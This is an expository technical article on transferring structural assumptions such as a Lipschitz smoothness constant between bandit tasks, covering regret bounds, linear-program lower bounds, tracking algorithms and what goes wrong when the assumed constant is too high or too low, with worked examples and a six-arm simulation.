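# Transferring structural assumptions, such as smoothness, between sequential decision tasks

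## What are structural assumptions, and what does it mean to transfer one?

Transfer learning is the part of machine learning that studies how experience from earlier tasks can improve performance on a new one. In a sequential decision task, a learner repeatedly acts and observes the result. It can carry over a record of which actions worked well in earlier tasks, but it can also carry over a more abstract restriction on what the new problem can look like. For instance, it may have found that similar actions always gave similar rewards, with the reward never changing faster than a certain rate as the action changed. Such a restriction is called a structural assumption, and the number or object that specifies it (here, the maximum rate of change) is its structural parameter.

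### Bandit problems and regret

The bandit problem is the simplest setting in which the question arises. A learner has K actions, called arms, and plays T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and sees a random reward from that arm only. Each arm i has a fixed mean reward θ(i), unknown to the learner, and the list θ = (θ(1), …, θ(K)) is the problem instance. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), a textbook, gives other examples, such as a news site choosing which headline to show or a doctor choosing among treatments. In all of them the learner has to divide its rounds between exploring arms it knows little about and exploiting the arm that looks best so far.

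Regret measures how well it does so. If θ* is the best mean reward and n_T(i) is the number of times the learner plays arm i in T rounds, then

R_T(θ) = Σ_i (θ* − θ(i)) · E[n_T(i)].

With two arms of mean 0.6 and 0.5, a learner that plays the worse one 200 times in 1,000 rounds has a regret of 200 × 0.1 = 20. A learner that permanently settles on the worse arm loses 0.1 in every round from then on, so it has linear regret, meaning its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T.

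Slivkins derives two kinds of regret bound from one algorithm, Successive Elimination, which plays all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its confidence interval lies wholly below another arm's. Up to constant factors, an arm whose mean is a gap Δ below the best is played about log T / Δ² times before being dropped. Each play adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds about log T / Δ in total. This bound grows only logarithmically with T, but it is instance-dependent because its coefficient depends on the gaps of the particular problem.

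Such a bound is useless when the gap is tiny. With T = 10,000, log T is about 9.2, so a gap of 0.001 gives a bound of 9,200, although a learner that played the worse arm in every round would lose only 10. With two arms, regret is largest, at roughly 300, when the gap is about 0.03. That gap is wide enough for wrong choices to matter and narrow enough to take nearly all 10,000 rounds to detect. Worst-case (or minimax) regret is the smallest regret bound that an algorithm can guarantee over every instance in a class. For K unrelated arms, it grows like √(KT).

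How much an assumption appears to help depends on whether we measure worst-case or instance-dependent regret. In *Transfer Learning in Bandits with Latent Continuity*, Park, Shin and colleagues use instance-dependent regret because worst-case regret comes mainly from arms that are almost as good as the best one. A worst-case analysis can therefore miss large reductions in regret on more typical instances.

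### Smoothness: the Lipschitz and Hölder conditions

If the arms are unrelated, the learner can't learn about one by sampling another, and regret grows with the number of arms. Structural assumptions link the arms. The usual ones, as Slivkins lists them, are that the mean reward is a linear, concave, or Lipschitz function of the arm's position. If it is linear, a few samples anywhere determine the whole line, so the learner can draw conclusions about distant arms. A Lipschitz condition is weaker and supports conclusions only about arms near those the learner has tried.

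To state the condition one first needs distances. An embedding places each arm i at a point x(i) in some space, and d(i,j) = ‖x(i) − x(j)‖ is then the distance between arms i and j. The Lipschitz condition requires, for every pair of arms,

|θ(i) − θ(j)| ≤ L · d(i,j).

The Lipschitz constant of an instance is the smallest L for which this holds, or equivalently the largest ratio of reward difference to distance. Park and colleagues write Φ(L; d) for the set of all instances that satisfy the condition. A smaller L gives a smaller set and therefore a stronger assumption.

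The following table gives two tasks with the same five arms, placed on a line.

| Arm | Position x | Mean reward in task A | Mean reward in task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On a line, we only need to compare neighbouring arms, because the slope between two distant arms is an average of the slopes in between. In task A, the mean changes fastest between arms 2 and 3, where it falls by 0.30 over a distance of 0.2, a ratio of 1.5. In task B, it changes fastest between arms 3 and 4, where it rises by 0.45 over a distance of 0.3, also a ratio of 1.5. Both tasks therefore have L = 1.5, although the best arm is arm 1 in task A and arm 4 in task B.

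Whether two tasks share a Lipschitz constant depends partly on how we choose to place the arms in the embedding. If we space the same five arms evenly, 0.25 apart, the constants differ, at 1.2 for task A and 1.8 for task B.

A Hölder condition generalises the Lipschitz one by adding an exponent α between 0 and 1:

|θ(i) − θ(j)| ≤ L · d(i,j)^α.

With α = 1 this is the Lipschitz condition. Smaller exponents allow sharper changes close to a point. At α = 1/2, the rewards of two arms 0.01 apart may differ by 0.1 · L, ten times what the Lipschitz condition allows. One can also include the exponent in the distance. Slivkins gives |x − y|^(1/d), for d ≥ 1, as an example of a valid distance on the unit interval. A reward function that is Lipschitz under that distance is Hölder with exponent 1/d under the ordinary one.

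### What a learner can carry from task to task

Lazaric's survey *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2012) sorts transferred knowledge into instances (samples from earlier tasks), representations (the form in which the learner describes a task and its solution) and parameters (the settings and starting values of the algorithm). For bandits, a slightly different division is more convenient. A learner can keep any of three things: its old reward samples or the estimates it made from them, a good starting policy, such as "begin with the arm that did best last time", or the structural assumption. Lazaric's scheme would put samples under instances and a starting policy mostly under parameters. A Lipschitz constant fits under both parameters and representations, since it is a setting of the algorithm that also narrows the set of reward functions the algorithm considers.

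Suppose a learner finishes task A and moves on to task B. The starting policy selects arm 1, the worst arm in task B.

The old samples do no better. Prevost, Mathieu and Maillard (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Problem-Dependent Bandit Policies for Transfer Learning*, worked out when such samples lower the regret that no good algorithm can avoid, for Gaussian rewards and a learner that knows how far each arm's mean may have shifted between tasks. Samples of a poor arm help in the long run only if its old mean plus the largest possible shift is below the best mean of the new task. Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies*, obtained the same condition for rewards between 0 and 1 and samples collected by an unknown earlier algorithm. Arm 1's mean moves by 0.60 between tasks A and B, so a single bound that covers all the arms must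 be at least 0.60. Adding 0.60 to the lowest mean in task A, 0.25, gives 0.85, which is above the 0.80 of the best arm in task B, so no arm meets the condition.

The constant L = 1.5 still holds in task B, where it lets the learner rule out arms it hasn't played. Suppose the learner has played arms 2 and 4 often enough to know their means to within 0.1. Arm 2's mean is then at most 0.35, and arm 4's is at least 0.70. Arm 3 is at a distance of 0.2 from arm 2, so its mean is at most 0.35 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.65. The same calculation gives at most 0.50 for arm 1, so neither arm 1 nor arm 3 can be the best. The learner still has to try arm 5, which is too far from the others for the bound to rule it out.

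A structural assumption is not always the better thing to transfer. If task B had repeated task A, transferring the policy "play arm 1" would have removed nearly all the regret, while transferring L would only have shortened the search. A Lipschitz constant contains less information than a set of reward estimates, but it can stay valid after changes that make the estimates useless. A learner can also have either kind of knowledge without the other. Prevost and colleagues (2026) study a learner that has old samples but assumes no relation between arms. *Lipschitz Bandits* (Magureanu, Combes and Proutiere, 2014) studies one that uses a Lipschitz relation between arms and has no old samples.

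### A sequence of tasks, and a wireless example

In the transfer problem set out by Park and colleagues, the learner goes through M earlier tasks, or episodes, with mean rewards θ_1, …, θ_M, and then faces task M + 1 with mean rewards θ. Each task lasts T rounds. The arms stay the same throughout, as does their embedding in the basic version. The rewards may change completely from one task to the next, as long as every instance lies in Φ(L; d) for one common L. Each earlier task has its own tightest constant L_m, and L is the largest of these. The learner cannot observe any L_m directly, because it has only noisy estimates of the mean rewards. It carries an estimate of L into task M + 1.

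Some earlier tasks may be much flatter than L allows. For example, a task in which every arm had a mean of 0.5 would have L_m = 0, so it would satisfy the common bound but provide no information about the value of L. The model assumes that the new task also obeys the bound, an assumption that data from the first M tasks cannot prove. Lazaric describes a common alternative, in which all tasks are drawn from one probability distribution and the learner aims to do well on average over future draws.

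Wireless transmission is a concrete example of this set-up. Under the 802.11 standards, the basis of Wi-Fi, a transmitter chooses a rate for each packet and then learns whether the packet arrived. Faster rates carry more data but fail more often, so the aim is to maximise throughput, which is the rate times the probability of success. If 54 megabits per second succeeds half the time and 36 megabits per second succeeds 90% of the time, their throughputs are 27 and 32.4 megabits per second, so the slower rate is better. *Optimal Rate Sampling in 802.11 Systems* (Combes, Proutiere and colleagues, 2013) treats this choice as a bandit problem in which the rates are the arms. The success probabilities depend on the radio channel, which changes when, for example, someone carries a laptop into another room.

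In the version of the problem that Park and colleagues later used for their experiments, each change of the channel starts a new task. Old packet counts no longer describe the channel, and the rate that used to be best may now lose most of its packets. But a limit on how sharply the success probability changes between one rate and the next may well persist. The division into tasks is a simplification, though. Combes and colleagues noted that channels often drift slowly, and they tracked the drift with a sliding window of recent packets instead of dividing time into separate tasks.

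They also relied on another kind of structure. A packet that gets through at a high rate would also have got through at a lower one, and they observed in practice that throughput rises to a single peak and then falls as the rate increases. A designer can build both facts into an algorithm once and for all because neither contains an unknown number, unlike a Lipschitz condition, whose constant someone has to supply.

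### The chicken-and-egg problem

Most algorithms for smooth bandits require the user to supply the smoothness parameters. Magureanu and colleagues assume that the learner knows L. Hadiji (2019) notes in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits* that the usual strategies for the Hölder case receive both L and α in advance. Potfer and Perchet (2026), in *Instance-dependent Stochastic Lipschitz bandit*, still give their learner an upper bound on L and describe this as standard, though they mention a few techniques that don't need one. Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu (2011), in *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant*, objected to the practice on principle, arguing that "it is the strategy that should adapt to the environment".

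A learner needs to know the structure to decide which arms it can ignore, but it needs samples of those same arms to find out what the structure is. Bubeck and colleagues described a narrow form of this circularity as the "chicken-egg problem". Their learner groups neighbouring arms into cells and treats each cell as one arm. The reward function has to be smooth only in a neighbourhood of its peak as wide as one cell, but the right cell width depends on L.

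Task B shows this circularity. If the learner knew that L = 1.5, it could skip arms 1 and 3 and play only arms 2, 4 and 5. Among those three arms, the largest slope is between arms 2 and 4, where the reward rises by 0.55 over a distance of 0.5, a slope of 1.1. If the learner had to estimate L from these arms alone, it would underestimate it, because the steepest slope in the task is between arm 4 and arm 3, which the assumption allowed it to skip. Earlier tasks can help because the learner has already collected their data. If it sampled arms 2 and 3 thoroughly in task A, it has seen a slope of 1.5 before task B begins.

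## How much does it help to know how smooth the rewards are?

An oracle learner is given the true Lipschitz constant, L, before the task begins. Its regret is the best we can expect from a learner that estimates L from earlier tasks. The reduction in regret from knowing L differs greatly between a continuum of arms and a finite set, and between worst-case and instance-dependent regret.

### A continuum of arms

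A price or a dosage can take any value in a range, so the learner has infinitely many arms and cannot try them all. Suppose the arms are the points of the cube [0,1]^d, where d is the number of quantities the learner sets. Bubeck and colleagues show how a learner that knows L can choose the width of the bins into which it groups neighbouring arms. The learner divides each side of the cube into m equal parts, which gives m^d bins. An ordinary bandit algorithm chooses among the bins, and the learner plays a random point in the chosen bin.

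The method loses reward in two ways. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, two points in the same bin are at most 1/m apart, so their means differ by at most L/m. Even a learner that always played the best bin could therefore lose up to L/m per round, or TL/m in total. The second loss is the regret of the bandit algorithm while it searches for the best bin. Bubeck and colleagues use an algorithm whose regret with N arms is at most 2√(2TN), which gives

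R_T ≤ TL/m + 2√(2T·m^d).

More bins shrink the first term and enlarge the second. Setting m to L^(2/(d+2))·T^(1/(d+2)), rounded up, balances them, and both terms are then of order

L^(d/(d+2)) · T^((d+1)/(d+2)).

With one dimension, L = 1 and a million rounds, the learner uses 100 bins, and the regret bound is about 10,000 + 28,000 = 38,000. If L is 8, the learner uses 400 bins and the bound doubles to about 77,000, since in one dimension it grows with the cube root of L. The bound grows faster in higher dimensions. For d = 10 it is of order L^(5/6)·T^(11/12), which is close to linear in T.

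A learner that doesn't know L can leave it out of the formula for m. Bubeck and colleagues point out that the bound then grows at the same rate in T but faster with L. In the example with L = 8, such a learner would use 100 bins, and its bound would be about 108,000 instead of 77,000. With L = 64, its bound would be 668,000 instead of 153,000. Knowing L therefore improves the bound by a factor that doesn't depend on T and is modest unless L is large.

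No algorithm can improve on the order of the oracle's bound in the worst case. Slivkins shows why with a reward function that is flat except for one small bump. Every arm has a mean of 1/2, except near a single best arm, where the mean rises with slope L to a peak of 1/2 + ε and falls again. The bump is 2ε/L wide, so it could sit in any of about L/(2ε) places, and the learner needs roughly 1/ε² samples at a place to notice it. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, there are 50 places that need 10,000 samples each, or 500,000 rounds in all. A learner with a million rounds therefore spends a large share of them away from the bump, losing 0.01 each time, and its regret is of the order of 10,000. Bubeck and colleagues prove the general version, in which every strategy has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times L^(d/(d+2))·T^((d+1)/(d+2)) once T is large enough. (They state the constant as 0.15,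 but the last step of their proof supports only about a quarter of that.)

Such functions are unusual. In *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces*, Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2008) complained that the lower-bound proof they examined used a contrived "needle in haystack" reward function, on which knowing the distances between arms is almost useless. Their zooming algorithm uses finer bins where rewards look high and coarser ones elsewhere. As stated in *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013), its regret bound has the same form as the worst-case one, but with d replaced by a smaller number, the zooming dimension, which measures how many bins it takes to cover the nearly optimal arms. If the reward falls away steadily on both sides of a single peak, a few bins are enough at every scale, so the zooming dimension is 0 and regret grows roughly like √T instead of T^(2/3). The algorithm doesn't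 need the zooming dimension as an input, but it does need L. Potfer and Perchet have since refined these rates for reward functions whose best arms form a region instead of isolated points.

Worst-case regret can also hide the benefit of knowing L when the number of arms is finite. With K arms evenly spaced on the unit interval and no assumed structure, the hardest instances have one arm that is better than all the others by about √(K/T). Once T exceeds roughly K³/L², this gap is small enough that these instances satisfy the Lipschitz condition anyway, so knowing L no longer improves the worst-case order √(KT). With 100 arms and L = 1, that happens at about a million rounds. For the same reason, *Exploration in Structured Reinforcement Learning* (Ok, Proutiere and Tranos, 2018) studies instance-dependent regret in Markov decision processes (MDPs), where actions also change the state of the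 environment.

### Finitely many arms: the most confusing alternative

Magureanu and colleagues found the lowest instance-dependent regret achievable when the learner knows L and there are finitely many arms with rewards of 0 or 1. Their result covers uniformly good algorithms, whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every instance in Φ(L). This excludes an algorithm that always plays arm 1, which has no regret when arm 1 is best. For large T, every uniformly good algorithm has a regret of at least about C(θ, L)·log T, where C(θ, L) is the minimum value of a linear program.

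To see where the constraints come from, consider what the learner could still be wrong about. A good algorithm soon plays the best arm nearly all the time, so it knows that arm's mean θ* very well. It still has to exclude the possibility that some other arm j is slightly better. Without structure, only samples of arm j bear on this. Under a Lipschitz condition, arm j could not have such a high mean unless its neighbours had fairly high means too, so samples of the neighbours also count as evidence. The alternative that is hardest to exclude raises arm j to θ* and raises every other arm only as far as the condition requires:

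λ_j(i) = max{θ(i), θ* − L·d(i,j)}.

Magureanu and colleagues call this the most confusing reward vector. If arm i is at least (θ* − θ(i))/L away from arm j, it keeps its true mean, so sampling it provides no evidence about arm j.

The program also needs a measure of evidence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

is the average evidence that one sample from an arm of mean p gives against the hypothesis that the mean is q. Let η(i)·log T be the number of times the learner plays arm i. The linear program is then

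minimise Σ_i (θ* − θ(i))·η(i)

subject to Σ_i η(i)·KL(θ(i)‖λ_j(i)) ≥ 1 for every suboptimal arm j, with every η(i) ≥ 0.

The learner looks for the set of samples that rules out every confusing alternative while adding the least regret. Ruling out each alternative takes total evidence of about log T, which lowers the probability of a mistake to about 1/T. A higher probability would add too much expected regret, because a mistake could cause regret proportional to T.

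Without structure, λ_j differs from θ only at arm j, so the learner can get evidence about an arm only by pulling it. The solution is then η(j) = 1/KL(θ(j)‖θ*). Task B from the previous section, where arm 4 is best with a mean of 0.80, illustrates the effect of knowing that L = 1.5.

| Arm | Gap to the best arm | Plays without structure (× log T) | Plays with L = 1.5 (× log T) |
|---|---|---|---|
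| 1 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.43 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 9.56 | 9.56 |
| Total regret | | 4.36 | 3.67 |

Knowing L lowers the regret by 16%. Most of the reduction comes from arms 1 and 2, which are only 0.1 apart, so much of the evidence about one also applies to the other. Arm 5 has no neighbour close enough to help, and it accounts for more than half of the remaining regret.

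Skipping an arm isn't always worthwhile, even when the Lipschitz condition allows it. The learner could rule out arm 3 by playing arm 2 alone, but that would take 7.6·log T plays and incur a regret of 4.2·log T. Getting all the evidence from arm 3 itself would incur a regret of only 0.94·log T.

### Algorithms that track the linear program

The learner can't solve this program in advance because the program contains the means the learner is trying to estimate. Structure-tracking algorithms solve it repeatedly with the current estimates and try to keep the number of plays of each arm close to the solution. Magureanu and colleagues gave the first such algorithm for Lipschitz bandits. *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits* (Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere, 2017) then introduced OSSB (Optimal Sampling for Structured Bandits), which accepts any known structure.

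In round t, OSSB gives each arm a quota of η(i)·log t plays, plus a small margin. If every arm has met its quota, OSSB plays the arm with the highest estimated mean. Otherwise, it plays the least-played arm if that arm has so few samples that its estimate could distort the program's solution, and if not, it plays the arm furthest behind its quota. Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere proved that the regret comes as close as desired to C(θ, L)·log T as the two tuning parameters shrink, provided that the best arm and the program's solution are both unique.

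More familiar algorithms can't always reach this limit, even with the correct structure. Upper-confidence-bound methods play the arm with the highest plausible mean, so they stop playing an arm once it is clearly bad, even though playing it may still lose less reward than any other way of learning about the remaining arms.

Ok and colleagues extended the tracking idea to MDPs with DEL (Directed Exploration Learning). A bandit problem is an MDP with a single state, so DEL covers bandits too. Park and colleagues simplified DEL into π(L), which takes the Lipschitz constant L as input, and they use π(L) for transfer. It adds a step before exploiting, playing each arm currently tied for best until that arm has at least about log t plays. It also treats any arm within a slowly shrinking margin of the best as possibly the best. Park and colleagues preferred DEL to OSSB because it behaved better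 in practice when the uniqueness assumptions failed. With the correct L and under such uniqueness assumptions, the regret of π(L) is at most (1 + λ)·C(θ, L)·log T for large T, where the user can make λ > 0 as small as desired.

Solving a linear program in every round takes computing time, and the solution may be sensitive to errors in the estimates. Magureanu and colleagues therefore also proposed a lighter algorithm, CKL-UCB. For each arm, it computes the highest mean compatible with the samples of all the arms, given L. If the arm with the best average so far also has the highest such value, the algorithm plays it. Otherwise, it plays the least-sampled arm among those with a higher value. They compared CKL-UCB with KL-UCB, a similar algorithm without the Lipschitz condition, on a problem with 46 arms and up to 500,000 rounds. Averaged over 150 runs, the regret of KL-UCB was typically about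 twice that of CKL-UCB.

Magureanu and colleagues also tested the algorithms on a continuum of arms over 25,000 rounds, with a triangular and a parabolic reward function. KL-UCB, applied to a simple grid of arms, beat some of the algorithms designed to exploit the Lipschitz condition. They attributed the extra regret of the zooming algorithm and a similar method to loose confidence bounds. CKL-UCB on the same grid did best. Knowing L evidently helps little if the algorithm uses its samples inefficiently in other ways.

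### A bound that does not grow with the number of arms

The value C(θ, L) has no simple formula, but Park and colleagues give an upper bound that shows what it depends on. Let Δ be the smallest gap between the best mean and that of any suboptimal arm, and let D be the dimension of the embedding. Then

C(θ, L) ≤ (8/Δ²) · min{K, (8L√D/Δ + 1)^D}.

The second term in the braces doesn't contain K, so if Δ, L and D stay fixed, extra arms eventually stop raising the bound. Ok and colleagues prove the general version for MDPs. Applied to bandits, their argument starts by picking the suboptimal arm with the largest gap and setting aside all arms within Δ/(4L) of it. This repeats with the remaining arms until none are left. The learner explores only the picked arms, playing each (8/Δ²)·log T times.

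Every suboptimal arm j is within Δ/(4L) of a picked arm. If arm j were as good as the best arm, the picked arm's mean would be at least θ* − Δ/4. But it is at most θ* − Δ, and the planned number of samples is more than enough to detect the difference. The regret therefore depends on how many arms the learner picks. The picked arms are more than Δ/(4L) apart, so only a limited number fit in the space, however large K is.

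If D = 1, L = 1 and Δ = 0.2, then 8/Δ² is 200 and the second term is 8/0.2 + 1 = 41. With 1,000 arms, the bound is 200 × 1,000 = 200,000 times log T without structure and 200 × 41 = 8,200 times log T with it.

This compares two loose upper bounds, not two regrets. Without structure, Ok and colleagues have a tighter bound of 2K/Δ, which is 10,000 here. Pinsker's inequality, KL(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)², lowers it further to K/(2Δ), or 2,500. That is less than the 8,200 bound for known L, even though knowing L can never make C(θ, L) larger than its value without structure. For a fairer comparison, we can apply the same inequality to the picked arms. At most 20 arms more than 0.05 apart fit on the unit interval, and each adds at most 8/(9Δ), about 4.4, so C(θ, L) is at most about 89. The ratio of the tighter bounds is about 28, close to the looser bounds' ratio of 24.

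The independence from K also holds only in the limit of very large T. To keep its estimates sound, π(L) plays every arm at least log t/log log t times. As a share of log t, this falls to zero so slowly that it is still 38% at a million rounds. With 1,000 arms, π(L) must by then have played each arm about five times, which takes more than 5,000 rounds in all, however smooth the rewards are. Even so, Ok and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small simulated MDP. After 50,000 steps, the version of DEL that used the Lipschitz condition had regret that barely grew with the number of states, and its advantage over the version without structure widened as they added states.

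### When the structure gives nothing

The bound also indicates when knowing L does not help. In the example above, the second term is smaller than K only if there are more than 41 arms. A larger L raises that threshold, to 401 for L = 10 and 2,001 for L = 50, so with 1,000 arms and L = 50 the bound is the same as without structure. Dimension matters even more, since with L = 1 and Δ = 0.2 the threshold is about 3,300 arms in two dimensions and 347,000 in three.

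These thresholds come from a loose bound, but the linear program gives an exact condition. If L·d(i,j) is at least θ* − θ(i) for every suboptimal arm i and every other suboptimal arm j, no arm provides evidence about another, and C(θ, L) equals its value without structure. A six-arm simulation by Park and colleagues meets this condition. Five arms are spaced 0.001 apart near one end of the interval, and the sixth is at the other end. The best arm has a mean of 0.2005, its four close neighbours have means of 0.0005, and L is 200. Smoothness therefore allows adjacent arms in the group to differ by 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, which is the whole gap between the best arm and its neighbours. Over 100 runs of 50,000 rounds, π(L) with the correct L had about the same regret as the version without structure.

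A small gap Δ increases both the number of picked arms and how much each one adds to the bound. Smoothness also limits Δ, because an arm at distance r from the best one can be worse by at most L·r. In the example with L = 1 and Δ = 0.2, the best arm must be at least 0.2 away from all 999 others (unless several arms tie for best). If the arms are evenly spaced on the unit interval, the best arm has a suboptimal neighbour at distance 1/(K − 1), so Δ is at most L/(K − 1). The second term is then at least 8(K − 1) + 1, which is more than K, so the part of the bound that doesn't depend on K never applies. The learner can still gain from shared evidence, as in task B, but refining the grid adds arms that are increasingly hard to distinguish from the best one.

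## What happens when the assumed Lipschitz constant is wrong?

An estimate of L from earlier tasks will rarely be exact, so the learner usually enters a new task with some other value, L′. If L′ is too high, the learner explores more than it needs to. If L′ is too low, it may never find the best arm. (A high Lipschitz constant means a rougher reward function, so authors who write of "overestimating the smoothness" mean that L′ is too low.)

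### Too high: the savings shrink

When L′ is above L, every instance in Φ(L) also belongs to Φ(L′), so the assumption is still true but weaker than it could be. In the linear program from the previous section, a higher L′ makes samples of an arm's neighbours weaker evidence against it, so the learner has to explore more. Park and colleagues conclude that C(θ, L) ≤ C(θ, L′) and that the regret of π(L′) is at most (1 + λ)·C(θ, L′)·log T for large T. The regret therefore stays logarithmic, and C(θ, L′) never exceeds its value for a learner that assumes no structure (L′ = ∞).

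In task B, where L = 1.5, the coefficient of log T is 3.67 with the correct constant and 4.10 with L′ = 3. At L′ = 6 and above, even arms 1 and 2 no longer provide evidence about each other, so the coefficient is 4.36, the same as without structure, and the 16% saving from the correct constant is lost.

Overestimating the Lipschitz constant does more harm when there are many arms. In the earlier example with 1,000 arms on a line, L = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the upper bound was 8,200·log T. Using L′ = 10 raises it to 80,200·log T, and at L′ = 25 it reaches 200,000·log T, the bound without structure. These bounds are loose, but they grow in proportion to L′, so a large overestimate can remove most of the benefit of learning from earlier tasks.

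### Too low: the best arm can drop out of sight

When L′ is below L, the true problem may lie outside Φ(L′), and the guarantee for π(L′) no longer applies. Suppose the learner in task B assumes L′ = 0.75, half the true value, and has sampled arms 3 and 5 often enough to know that their means are 0.35 and 0.60. Arm 4 is 0.3 from arm 3, so under this assumption its mean is at most 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.575. That is below 0.60, so the learner settles on arm 5 without trying arm 4. The true mean of arm 4 is 0.80, so the learner loses 0.20 in every remaining round.

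Further plays of arm 5 won't reveal the error, because they confirm that its mean is 0.60. Only samples of arm 4 could contradict the assumption. An underestimate can therefore stop the learner from collecting the samples that would reveal the error, whereas an overestimate makes it collect samples it doesn't need.

*Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (Gur, Momeni and Wager, 2019) describes the same trade-off for problems in which the learner sees some information before each choice. Its example is Netflix picking an image to advertise a film based on the user's viewing history. The system runs needless experiments if its designer assumes that preferences change more sharply with that history than they do, and it may run too few if the designer assumes that they change more gently.

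A learner can sometimes do well even when it underestimates the constant. With L′ = 1, the limit on the mean of arm 4 is 0.65, which is above 0.60, so the learner tries the arm and discovers how good it is, even though task B lies outside Φ(1). *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) gives similar examples for algorithms that assume linear rewards. In these examples, regret still grows more slowly than T, although the model's error is larger than the gap between the best arm and the others. Success seems to depend on whether the learner, despite the wrong assumption, still tries the best arm often enough to recognise it.

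### A simulation with six arms

The six-arm problem of Park and colleagues, in which knowing L brought no benefit, also shows how much harm assuming too low a constant can do. Arm 1 is at position 0 and has a mean of 0.1. Arms 2 to 6 are spaced 0.001 apart, from 0.995 to 0.999, and each has a mean of 0.0005 except arm 4, the best arm, whose mean is 0.2005. The true constant of 200 comes entirely from the difference between arm 4 and its neighbours. If arm 4 had the same mean as they do, the constant would be only 0.1, the slope between arms 1 and 2.

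The experiment compared four versions of the algorithm, each run 100 times for 50,000 rounds. The version that assumed no structure and the one that used the correct Lipschitz constant had similar, logarithmic regret. Average regret grew almost linearly for the version that used a constant of 0.1 and the one that recalculated its estimate of the constant, L, after every round.

A few disastrous runs can produce such an average. A learner that settles on arm 1 loses 0.1005 per round, or about 5,000 over the task, so six such runs in 100 add about 300 to the mean even if the other 94 go well. The histogram of final regrets shows that a minority of runs failed catastrophically, both with the fixed 0.1 and with the running estimate. In the 2021 conference version, Park and colleagues reported that the running estimate did even worse than the fixed 0.1. Each average depends heavily on a few failed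 runs, so that ranking may well be due to chance.

### How a constant of 0.1 hides arm 4

Suppose the first few plays of arm 4 bring no reward, and arm 1 leads with an estimated mean of 0.1. The learner still has to exclude the possibility that arm 4 is at least as good. If θ̂(i) is the estimated mean of arm i, the linear program's constraint for arm 4 is

Σ_i η(i)·KL(θ̂(i) ‖ max{θ̂(i), 0.1 − L′·d(i,4)}) ≥ 1.

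Arm 3 is 0.001 away from arm 4. With L′ = 0.1, arm 3 would need a mean of at least 0.1 − 0.0001 = 0.0999 if arm 4 had a mean of 0.1. Arm 3's estimated mean is about 0.0005, so each play of it adds KL(0.0005‖0.0999), or about 0.102, to the sum. A play of arm 4 would add almost the same amount if its mean were as low as it looks. The constraint therefore requires about 9.8·log T plays of the group, or 106 over 50,000 rounds, and which of the five arms the learner plays makes almost no difference to the program.

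With L′ = 200, the expression 0.1 − 200 × 0.001 is negative, so arm 3 contributes nothing and the learner has to play arm 4 itself 106 times. Arm 4 gives a reward in about one play in five, so over that many plays the learner is practically certain to notice.

The algorithm's minimum of log t/log log t plays per arm gives little protection. As written, it forces a fifth play of arm 4 at about round 5,500 and a sixth only at about round 330,000. Park and colleagues allow a constant factor in front of the formula, which would force more plays. The chance that five plays of arm 4 all yield no reward is 33%. The forced plays never stop, so a learner stuck on arm 1 would probably escape eventually, but perhaps only after millions of rounds.

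The low constant, 0.1, would be correct in a slightly different task where arm 4 had a mean of 0.0005 like its neighbours. By the linear program's estimate, it would cut the regret over 50,000 rounds in that task from about 53 to about 11. The learner can't tell this flat task from the real one until arm 4 gives its first reward, so an algorithm that reduces regret in the flat task by neglecting arm 4 must risk missing it in the real one. The low constant reduces regret by about 42 in the flat task but could add about 5,000 in the real one, so it is worth using only if the chance of getting stuck is below about 1 in 120.

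In *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, Ghosh and Chowdhury (2017) proved a result of this type for linear rewards. Any algorithm with optimal regret on perfectly linear problems must have regret that grows linearly with time on some problems in which a few arms depart from the linear pattern. The same reliance on linearity that makes the algorithm efficient also causes this failure.

### An estimate that reinforces its own error

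The running estimate in the simulation was the steepest slope between any two estimated means,

L̂_t = max over pairs i ≠ j of |θ̂_t(i) − θ̂_t(j)| / d(i,j).

A learner that keeps updating its estimate of the Lipschitz constant does not always recover from a bad start. In 6 of the 100 runs, the estimate was still near 0.1 after 50,000 rounds.

Park and colleagues trace the failure to an unlucky start in which arm 1 gives high rewards and the other five arms give almost none. Arm 1 is far from the others, so even a large difference in estimated means gives a gentle slope, and L̂_t is close to 0.1. With such a low constant, the learner treats the other five arms as nearly identical and rarely plays them. It therefore has few chances to observe rewards from arm 4, and the estimate stays low. In the runs with the lowest 5% of final estimates, the learner took arm 1 to be the best arm, and L̂_t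 stayed near 0.1 almost throughout.

A single reward could break the cycle. If arm 4 gave its first reward on its sixth play, its estimated mean would rise to 1/6, and the slope to a neighbour that had never given a reward would be about 167. The learner would then be likely to play arm 4 again. In the six failed runs, it apparently played arm 4 too rarely for this to happen.

The assumed constant tends to be too low, which is the dangerous direction. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over the whole space, so data that leave some points untried can set a lower limit on it but not an upper one. The six-arm learner has tried every arm, but an arm with only a few unrewarded plays could still hide a spike almost as easily as an untried one.

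Park and colleagues also repeated the experiment over 100 consecutive tasks, raising all six means by the same random amount and multiplying the forced exploration by five. The running estimate was again too low in some tasks, and the learner that used it had much larger total regret than the learners that took their constant from earlier tasks.

### The damage depends on the algorithm

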